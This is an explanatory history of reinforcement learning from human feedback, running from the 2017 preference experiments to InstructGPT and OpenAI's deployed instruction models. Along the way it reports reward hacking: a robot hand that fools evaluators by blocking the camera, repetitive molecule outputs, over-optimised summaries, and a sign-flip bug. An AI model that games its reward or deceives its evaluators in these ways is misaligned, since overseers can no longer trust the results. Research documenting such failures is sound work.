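All this took little human effort. The contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing for a game cost about $25. An Atari program needs thousands of hours of play, too much for a person to watch, but people saw well under 1% of what the system did.

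### The backflip, and what went wrong

The method is only useful where no programmed reward exists, so the researchers also used it to teach new behaviours. In the best-known example, the simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons. These took one evaluator less than an hour, while the robot needed about 70 hours of simulated practice. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers add that they spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant flip. They also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the demonstrations don't show that untrained contractors could have done the same.

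Two failures from the project resemble problems that later appeared in language models. The first occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy then reached situations that no evaluator had seen, and the predictor scored them wrongly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In the second failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. More comparisons can help when the predictor is wrong about what evaluators prefer, but not when the evaluators are fooled.

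The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict numerical scores, while on Atari neither was consistently better. The predictor learned more from clips than from single frames. Choosing the questions on which the predictors disagreed worsened performance on some tasks, even though much of the earlier research had gone into choosing questions.

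### Which parts were new?

Most parts of Christiano and colleagues' method have a clear predecessor. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 work by Akrour's team, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson's.

| Part of the method | Earlier example | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula linking scores to choices | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | Allowance for random answers |
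| Learned model of a person's judgements | Knox and Stone | Neural network trained on comparisons |
| Score fitted to rankings of behaviour | Akrour and colleagues | Reward for each moment, not a whole demonstration |
| Comparison of short clips | Wilson and colleagues | Clips from different starting situations |
| Real people as judges | Knox and Stone | Thousands of comparisons for one task |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presents scale as its contribution. Akrour's team had worked on small problems, with scores that were weighted sums of a limited set of features. The 2017 robots had dozens of moving parts, and the Atari system learned from the picture on the screen. The new experiments used about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time, because people can judge a two-second clip quickly. Working at this scale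 took substantial engineering, since the neural network's estimate of the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it.

Researchers have a strong incentive to make their work sound original, so this acknowledgment of earlier work is believable. It doesn't make clear whether these researchers started from the earlier papers or noticed the resemblance when they wrote up their results.

### The stated motive

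Paul Christiano explained the reasons for the project in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The essay mentions none of the earlier preference-learning papers and dates Christiano's involvement to a 2015 post. At that time, Christiano believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. Christiano also expected simple versions of this method to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge, and was more interested in remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help with parts of a task they could not handle alone.

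All such remedies need a system that can learn from slow, expensive human judgements. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought this was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. RLHF was meant to change their minds. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, the first plan was to use artificial feedback and show that a practical amount was enough. Dario Amodei, then his manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing.

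An interested party wrote this recollection two months after ChatGPT came out, in reply to critics who thought RLHF had sped up dangerous progress. But documents from 2017, which could not have been influenced by ChatGPT's success, support the main point. The paper cites worries about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values, and OpenAI introduced the work as a step towards safe AI and as typical of what its safety team did.

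The same documents also give an engineering reason. Deep reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where a programmer could write down the reward, and the researchers wanted to extend it to jobs like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Akrour's team had started from much the same difficulty with robot swarms, and Knox and Stone wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach machines. The idea therefore did not require concern about AI safety. That concern may better explain the choice of experiment, because someone who wants to prove that people can steer advanced AI has a reason to use real human judges and the strongest learning systems available.

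### How far back should the credit go?

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins its history of RLHF in 1662, when the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook, advised readers to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with how probable it is. It then covers Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, Frank Ramsey's work on probability and belief, and Richard Bellman's 1957 equation for calculating future reward step by step. Other histories often begin with the 2017 paper, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick cite when they define the technique.

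Lambert and colleagues use this longer history to expose assumptions that RLHF inherited, such as the belief that every preference can be measured and expressed as a number. Engineers can inherit an assumption from Bentham without having read him. But the chain is weak as a claim about descent, and their own timeline separates the continuous development of a technology from looser conceptual links.

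A survey by Wirth, Akrour, Gerhard Neumann and Fürnkranz, also from 2017, gives a more useful history. It treats preference-based reinforcement learning as an existing field and sorts its methods by what they learn. Some learn a policy directly, as Wilson's did. Others learn a model that predicts preferences between actions, as Cheng and Fürnkranz's did, or a utility function, which is a score, as Akrour's did. Modern reward models belong to this last group. The OpenAI and DeepMind paper was therefore a large advance within one branch of a field that was at least six years old.

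In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced that Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning. The ACM cited ChatGPT as a recent achievement and described RLHF as the second of two phases in its training. Crediting reinforcement learning is reasonable, because the third stage of RLHF needs a reinforcement learning algorithm. But Barto and Sutton's best-known work concerns how to learn from a reward once there is one, and RLHF's distinctive step is getting the reward from people. Sutton also has a closer connection to RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2011 paper he co-wrote, in which a person trained the controller of an artificial limb by giving it rewards.

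These accounts disagree less sharply when compared by what would be missing without each proposed origin. Without reinforcement learning there would be no RLHF in the strict sense, but the game-playing programs of the 2010s also depended on it, so it explains little about chat assistants in particular. Bradley and Terry's paper was replaceable, since Zermelo had the formula and Thurstone had a near-equivalent that Wilson's team used successfully. Without the 2011–2014 work, we would lose the first known systems that improved their behaviour by fitting a score to comparisons, though a team with Christiano's aims might have developed the same approach anyway. Without the 2017 paper, we would still have the idea but lose the evidence that it worked with deep networks, real people and a practical number of judgements.

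There is therefore good evidence that safety researchers made learning from comparisons practical for deep learning, but they did not invent it. Its application to conversation also had a precursor, since Christiano and colleagues list among earlier work a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama, Toyomi Meguro and Yasuhiro Minami on using preferences to control a dialogue system.

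## How did the method move from games and robots to text?

Paul Christiano meant to apply RLHF to language models soon after the 2017 experiments. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls planning to finish a version by mid-2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype on an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of neural network than the transformers used in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018, which published its first paper in September 2019.

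Christiano does not explain why the prototype disappointed, but text poses an obvious difficulty that robots do not. A simulated robot can start with random movements that people can still compare, because one fall may be slightly better than another. GPT-2 chooses each token from a list of 50,257, so there are more than 10^112 possible passages of 24 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. Reinforcement learning on text therefore has to start from a model that already writes well, and LSTMs often did not. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) described typical LSTM text as changing topic so fast that it made almost no sense. Better pretrained models solved this problem. Reinforcement learning also has to improve the model without destroying what it has already learned, and the KL penalty, which Jaques and Gu's team had tried on melodies, helped with that.

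### A penalty from music

Jaques and Gu's team, from Google Brain and several universities, trained an LSTM on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes were in passages that repeated one note too often. The researchers turned rules from a book on composition into a reward, with points for staying in key and a penalty of 100 for each excessive repetition. When they trained on this reward alone, the network lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network assigned its notes about the same probability as notes picked at random from the 38 options.

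They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and trained the new one to maximise the average of

r / c − KL

where r is the reward, KL is the divergence from the frozen copy, and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives r − c·KL, which is the objective of RLHF with c in place of β. In one of their three versions, the probability of each note was the original network's probability multiplied by the exponential of a learned value. The ideal RLHF model has the same form, applied to whole replies instead of single notes. Excessive repetition almost disappeared in all three versions, and listeners rated the melodies from each above those of the original network.

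Control theorists had already studied controllers that are penalised for departing from a default behaviour, and Jaques and colleagues cite work on this from 2007. Their contribution was to use a pretrained neural network as the default. They did this because hand-written rewards are incomplete, as their second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, showed. The model learned to score well by writing the one-letter molecule "N" repeatedly, or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add rules against both.

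### Learning from users' reactions

In July 2019 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied the penalty to conversation. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They calculated rewards from the users' reactions, such as how positive their messages were, how much they typed, and how many times they wrote "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

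Without the KL penalty, one chatbot asked a question in every turn and padded every sentence to the 30-token limit, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible, cheerful replies. Online workers rated them on five qualities, and their total scores rose from about 12 to between 14 and 15 out of a possible 35. But the rewards captured only part of what makes a good conversation. The scores were still low, and the training did not raise the quality ratings above those of the starting model.

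This team knew about the 2017 experiments but chose a different method. They cited Christiano's paper as an example of asking people to press a button, an approach they said "does not scale". Their own results gave this view some support. A chatbot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes did worse than one trained on the sentiment of their messages, because users seldom voted.

Machine translation researchers had run into similar trouble. In July 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber called translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). "Bandit", a term borrowed from slot machines, means that the system learns how good its own translation was, but not what a better one would have looked like. The researchers simulated the feedback, making it noisy and skewed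 to resemble real ratings, and their algorithm still improved the translations.

Real ratings proved harder to use. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used data from the shopping site eBay and described the study as the first real-world use of such methods in translation. Users' five-star ratings were too unreliable to improve the translations significantly, but signals from a task in which people searched across languages did improve them. A month later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler released *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which they learned estimates of the reward from human judgements of translations. They studied how closely the estimates matched the judgements and concluded that the quality of the estimates depends on how reliable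 the judgements are. They had built a reward model for text, though they did not call it that, more than a year before OpenAI's first one appeared.

The common obstacle in all of this work was that ordinary users give sparse and careless ratings. The eBay and MIT teams responded by inferring preferences from users' behaviour, while OpenAI paid people to compare outputs.

### GPT-2 learns to copy

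In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues replaced the 2017 system's randomly initialised networks with two copies of a pretrained model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One copy became the policy, which writes the text, and the other became the reward model. They trained the policy with PPO and used a KL penalty to keep it close to the original GPT-2.

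Contractors hired through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, which saved them from rereading the prompt for every pair. The researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula so that the probability of choosing an output is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four. An output one point ahead of three equal rivals has a 48% chance of being chosen, compared with 73% against a single rival. An earlier version used ratings from 1 to 10, but two good judges often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model improved.

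Two of the four tasks were about style. GPT-2 continued short excerpts from books, and the contractors chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation, depending on the task. With about 5,000 choices for each task, the trained models beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference. For happiness, the researchers also trained a model on the scores of a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative. Judges preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

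The contractors judged only style in these tasks, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent. In a test without it, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted the penalty's strength, β, during training. They raised it by up to 2% at a time when the model had drifted further than a chosen target and lowered it when the model had drifted less. The target for happiness was a KL divergence of 10, at which the model's continuations are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely as under the original GPT-2.

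The other two tasks were summarising news articles and summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit, with 60,000 choices for each. Contractors preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. However, the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. It was somewhat selective, usually skipping greetings and other preamble. But a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of every text beat it in 60% of comparisons on news and 55% on Reddit.

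The one advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model. 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The contractors had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so this accuracy was what the researchers had asked for. But accuracy did not explain why contractors preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries written by people, which the researchers themselves thought were better. The likely reason, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), is that contractors wanted to work fast and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied.

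Ziegler and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the order that later became standard. The resulting model copied whole sentences much less often, 30% of the time for news and 6% for Reddit. Contractors still preferred the copying model's summaries in 74% and 80% of comparisons, so following their preference would have meant dropping supervised fine-tuning.

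In another mishap, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text that contractors liked least. That alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run, so nobody stopped it.

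The 2019 results show that the 2017 method could steer a large language model with a manageable number of human choices. They are much weaker evidence that the method made the model more useful. The researchers acknowledged that the judges who scored the final models came from the same pool as those who had trained them. High scores could therefore mean only that the models had learned to satisfy the shortcuts those judges used.

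### Better judges and larger models

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was about summarising Reddit posts, and much of the change was in how the team managed its labellers. In 2019, the team had collected choices while the model trained, so labellers had to answer within about 30 minutes, and the team often noticed a drop in the quality of their answers only after training had ended. For the 2020 paper, the team collected a large batch of comparisons, trained the models, and then collected another batch.

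The researchers hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements over video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, the researchers had agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with contractors only about 40%. The levels are not comparable, because the 2019 choices were among four options instead of two and guessing would give 25% rather than 50%, but contractors now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

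This is also the best answer to a criticism from translation researchers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) complained that OpenAI's papers had promoted pairwise preferences without anyone evaluating how reliable they were. That was too harsh, since both papers report agreement rates. But agreement shows only that judges apply the same standard, which can be a bad one, as it was with the contractors in 2019.

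The technical changes were smaller. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3. The team first trained each one with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and the KL penalty then discouraged drift from this fine-tuned model. The reward model learned from pairs of summaries, and the dataset the team released contains 64,832 of these pairs. A network separate from the policy predicted the reward for PPO, because sharing parameters could damage the policy early in training.

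Judges preferred the small RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model reached about 70%. Contractors liked longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit. Correcting for length lowered the 70% figure to about 65%. The same model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its human feedback had covered only Reddit.

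This experiment does not show whether the gain came from reinforcement learning or from replacing poor examples with careful human judgement. The supervised models had imitated Reddit users, who often summarise badly, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of good demonstrations for comparison.

The paper also contains an early measurement of over-optimisation in a language model. The researchers took an earlier reward model, trained a series of policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but after enough of it, people tended to reject the summaries that the reward model scored highest. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives the example of a post by a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary began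 "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later included swearing.

Optimising ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, failed sooner and at a lower quality than optimising the learned reward. The learned reward was therefore a better target than the usual alternative, but it had its own biases. When contractors improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

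### Summaries of whole books

A year later the team tried a task that contractors could hardly judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters to summarise novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. Contractors compared outputs at each level without reading the rest of the book, which made each judgement more than 50 times cheaper. On 40 popular books from 2020, the best model's summaries were much worse than human ones on average, though just over 5% were rated 6 out of 7.

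A side experiment matters more for the history of RLHF because it filled the gap left in 2020. Wu and colleagues had the same trained contractors write demonstrations and make comparisons for short passages. With a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. At twice that scale, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone. Comparisons also took a third as long as demonstrations. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning added something beyond imitation, at least for summaries and once the model was already competent.

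### Whom did OpenAI credit?

In September 2019, the same month as the paper by Ziegler's team, Böhm, Gao and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, which also used learned rewards for summaries. According to Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm's team learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained to maximise ROUGE. The paper cites the translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, and a summarising system called APRIL, the name Akrour's team had given their robot-learning method in 2012. These citations suggest that Böhm's team came to learned rewards through translation research and the older field of preference learning, though they may also have known of the 2017 experiments.

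The two OpenAI papers cite all this outside work between them, but for different things.

| Outside work | Cited in 2019 by Ziegler and colleagues for | Cited in 2020 by Stiennon and colleagues for |
|---|---|---|
| *Sequence Tutor* | The KL penalty; rewards from music theory | Reinforcement learning on automatic scores |
| Jaques and colleagues on dialogue | The KL penalty; implicit preferences as rewards | The KL penalty; human feedback in dialogue |
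| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated human errors | Reinforcement learning on automatic scores |
| Kreutzer and colleagues on eBay | Not cited | Human feedback in translation |
| Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler | Reward learning for translation | Not cited |
| Böhm and colleagues | Concurrent work | Learned rewards for summaries |

Most of these citations only place the work in its field. The citation for the KL penalty is stronger evidence that the idea came from the cited papers, because Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following both Jaques papers, used the same formula, and had nothing to gain by crediting others for it. Stiennon and colleagues likewise named Böhm's paper beside Ziegler's as work they followed. They also traced their reward modelling to "learning to rank", a field in which researchers had trained search engines on people's clicks since at least 2002. OpenAI gave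 outside research less credit in its public announcement, which described the approach as following directly from the company's own earlier work and mentioned the other summarisation research in a separate sentence.

### What was in print by the end of 2020

By then, Stiennon and colleagues had published a full account of the three stages that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, including the convention of shifting the reward so that human-written examples average zero.

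OpenAI did not invent every part of the method. Jaques and her colleagues at Google Brain, MIT and elsewhere introduced the KL penalty for pretrained generators. The translation researchers were the first to learn rewards from human judgements of text, and Böhm's team used such rewards for summaries at the same time as OpenAI. OpenAI had itself introduced PPO in 2017. Its clearest contributions were turning a large pretrained model into both the policy and the reward model, and finding out how to collect useful comparisons. Collecting them depended as much on management as on mathematics, and the failure of 2019 suggests that the method would have been of little use without them.

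Christiano recalls that the 2020 result seemed "production-ready", and that some of the team began applying it to products. But it was ready only for summaries. Every prompt in the experiments asked for one, so the contractors needed only one definition of a good answer. The group had not yet published a paper in which it trained a single model to handle whatever a customer might type, using demonstrations and comparisons that covered a similar range of requests. Stiennon and colleagues listed dialogue and question answering among the tasks still to try.

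## Were the first commercial instruction models trained the way the paper describes?

No, OpenAI put its first instruction model on its API in January 2021, but the first one it described as trained against a reward model was text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022. For the 22 months in between, OpenAI's documents indicate that its instruction models learned by imitating good answers. The InstructGPT paper appeared during that period but describes a different set of models with the same name.

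### From summaries to anything a customer types

Ouyang and colleagues kept the three training stages that OpenAI had used for summaries and widened the range of prompts. Contractors classified 46% of the prompts in the comparison data as requests to write something, 12% as general questions, 11% as brainstorming and only 4% as requests for a summary.

Some customer requests were sensitive, so the researchers screened contractors for their ability to handle them. They checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, looking for about 75% agreement, and graded the candidates' answers to sensitive requests. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors later answered a demographic survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, and three-quarters of respondents were under 35.

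The training prompts came from two sources:

| Stage | Written by contractors | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that contractors had provided demonstrations on prompts submitted by customers, but customers submitted only 11% of the demonstration prompts. The contractors also wrote fewer separate instructions than the table suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of solved examples.

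Customers trying out an earlier instruction model, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone, wrote most of the prompts used in the research on reinforcement learning.

The paper's main technical addition was the pretraining text in the third stage. Training maximised the usual reward minus the KL penalty, plus

γ · (average log-probability the model gives to pretraining text)

The extra term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. This counteracts the loss of skills that the contractors' rankings did not cover. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining passages as replies scored by the reward model. With γ at zero, the method is ordinary RLHF. The term made little difference to how much contractors liked the replies.

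### A small model beats a large one

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen opening text. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

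Prompts that customers had written for instruction models might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3. The results hardly changed.

People preferred the small model to GPT-3 because it did what they asked, even though it knew less. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, while GPT-3 scored 78%. The preference is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it seems, because the small model was trained on both demonstrations and rankings and GPT-3 on neither, so either could have produced the improvement.

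### FLAN and T0

By the time of the announcement, other researchers had published a cheaper way to make instruction models. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from a collaboration organised by the AI company Hugging Face, both appeared in autumn 2021. The researchers took existing academic datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and rephrased each item as an instruction with a known answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these items taught a model to follow instructions it had not seen before, without anyone writing or ranking new replies.

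Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They picked the best version of each model with their own reward model, which should have helped in the comparison with InstructGPT because the contractors judging the outputs had also supplied the reward model's training rankings. Even so, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

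The FLAN and T0 models also lost to OpenAI's purely supervised model, winning only 30% and 27% of comparisons with it, while InstructGPT won 73%. Moving from academic datasets to demonstrations of what customers wanted therefore made about as much difference as all the training that came after them. The researchers attribute the weaker results of FLAN and T0 to academic datasets favouring tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

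InstructGPT had an advantage because it was tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on. The result is therefore a fair guide to what OpenAI's customers would have liked, but weak evidence about which method is better in general.

### What did reinforcement learning add to the demonstrations?

The 73% preference is the paper's strongest evidence for the later stages, but the supervised model did better on some other measures. The first four rows below come from a table OpenAI published with the announcement. The rest are the paper's scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

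| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity when told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity without instructions (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
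| Toxicity when told to be offensive (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Evenness between gendered pronouns (Winogender) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Evenness between social groups (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |

The most awkward result for RLHF concerns invented facts. Contractors checked tasks in which the reply should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a supplied article. InstructGPT added outside information more than twice as often as the supervised model did. In their list of main findings, Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, giving rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Another document gives InstructGPT's rate as 17%. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but the supervised model's rate is well below both figures.

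Two features of the data may account for this. For the training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness, but they reversed that order for the final tests. The reward model would then have learned to favour a full, useful-looking reply over a cautious one. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts written by contractors, and a model that writes a dozen words has few chances to invent anything. Similarly, the supervised model was the least toxic in human ratings but also the least liked, which the researchers thought might mean its replies were very short or broken.

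InstructGPT does better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, including in the paper's own results. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, 69% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers were both true and informative, against 27% for the supervised model. The lead almost disappears in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, at 29% against 27%. It also depends on requiring answers to be informative as well as true. When the prompt combined sample questions with advice to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, 85% of the supervised model's answers were true, compared with 61% of InstructGPT's, but only 21% of the supervised model's answers were both true and informative.

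OpenAI described the announced figures as averages across model sizes. For toxicity, that appears to be a mistake, since all three numbers match the paper's scores for the largest models alone. The toxicity numbers also come from the test most favorable to InstructGPT, in which the prompt asks for respectful language. Without that request, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. When asked to be offensive, it was much more toxic than the other two models because it followed the instruction.

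The bias tests measure how evenly a model divides its probability between two versions of a sentence, with a score of 1 meaning an even split. The supervised model's split is the least even. That may only mean that its predictions are more certain in general, which the researchers suspected was true of all their instruction-trained models.

On standard academic tests the outcome depends on the pretraining text. These are the largest models' scores without solved examples in the prompt:

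| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Resolving a pronoun (WSC) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
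| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| News summaries | 19.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone did worse than supervised training on translation and all three kinds of question answering, often by a wide margin. With pretraining text mixed in, InstructGPT scored higher than the supervised model on four of the nine tests and lower on five. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored higher on six of the eight tests that have such a version. The paper's scores for Reddit summaries are identical to its scores for news summaries, which looks like a copying error.

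None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised model was trained on 16 passes through the demonstrations, while InstructGPT started from a different supervised model, trained on two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. This is probably a minor problem, because the researchers found that the choice of starting model mattered little to the final result. A bigger problem is that InstructGPT's training also used rankings for 33,000 prompts, which the supervised model never used. A fairer comparison would be with a model that also learned from those judgements, by imitating the outputs that contractors liked best. The paper doesn't include such a model, although OpenAI was selling one.

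### What customers got

OpenAI trained the default models on its API by a slightly different method from the RLHF it explained in the body of its announcement of 27 January 2022. In a footnote, it wrote that the deployed models were "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback data by "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication. Without the footnote, a reader would conclude that customers were using RLHF models, because the body explains RLHF, presents "the resulting InstructGPT models", and then states that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default.

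About ten months later, OpenAI described the training in a short documentation page called its model index for researchers, with a table that grouped its instruction models by three training methods. A translation of the table on the Chinese website cfanz.cn lists davinci-instruct-beta under supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME, and only text-davinci-003 under PPO with a reward model. Two smaller models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, were also FeedME models.

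| Date | Model | Training | RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | davinci-instruct-beta | Imitation of human demonstrations | No |
| January 2022 | text-davinci-001 | FeedME | No |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT research models, in the paper | PPO against a reward model, with pretraining text | Yes |
| 2022, before November | text-davinci-002 | FeedME | No |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model | Yes |

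The second date is an inference. OpenAI's announcement does not name the new default models, but text-davinci-001 was the direct successor to davinci-instruct-beta. The release date of text-davinci-003 comes from *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's contractors.

Given the table, it is hard to accept OpenAI's description of January 2022 as the first time it applied its alignment research to its product. If "alignment research" covers any training on contractors' answers, the first application came a year earlier with davinci-instruct-beta, and OpenAI said that InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year. If it means RLHF, the first documented application to these models came in November 2022. The change in January 2022 was that customers got an instruction model by default.

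Ouyang and colleagues similarly write in the paper that they had validated alignment techniques "in the real world". They had tested RLHF on real customers' prompts, and paid contractors judged the results. This test was considerably more realistic than one using an academic dataset, but it differs from running a business on the resulting model.

Even text-davinci-003 may not have followed the paper exactly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, called it largely equivalent but not identical to the InstructGPT models. The index described the model's PPO training only as similar to the paper's, and the table has no entry for whether OpenAI mixed in pretraining text.

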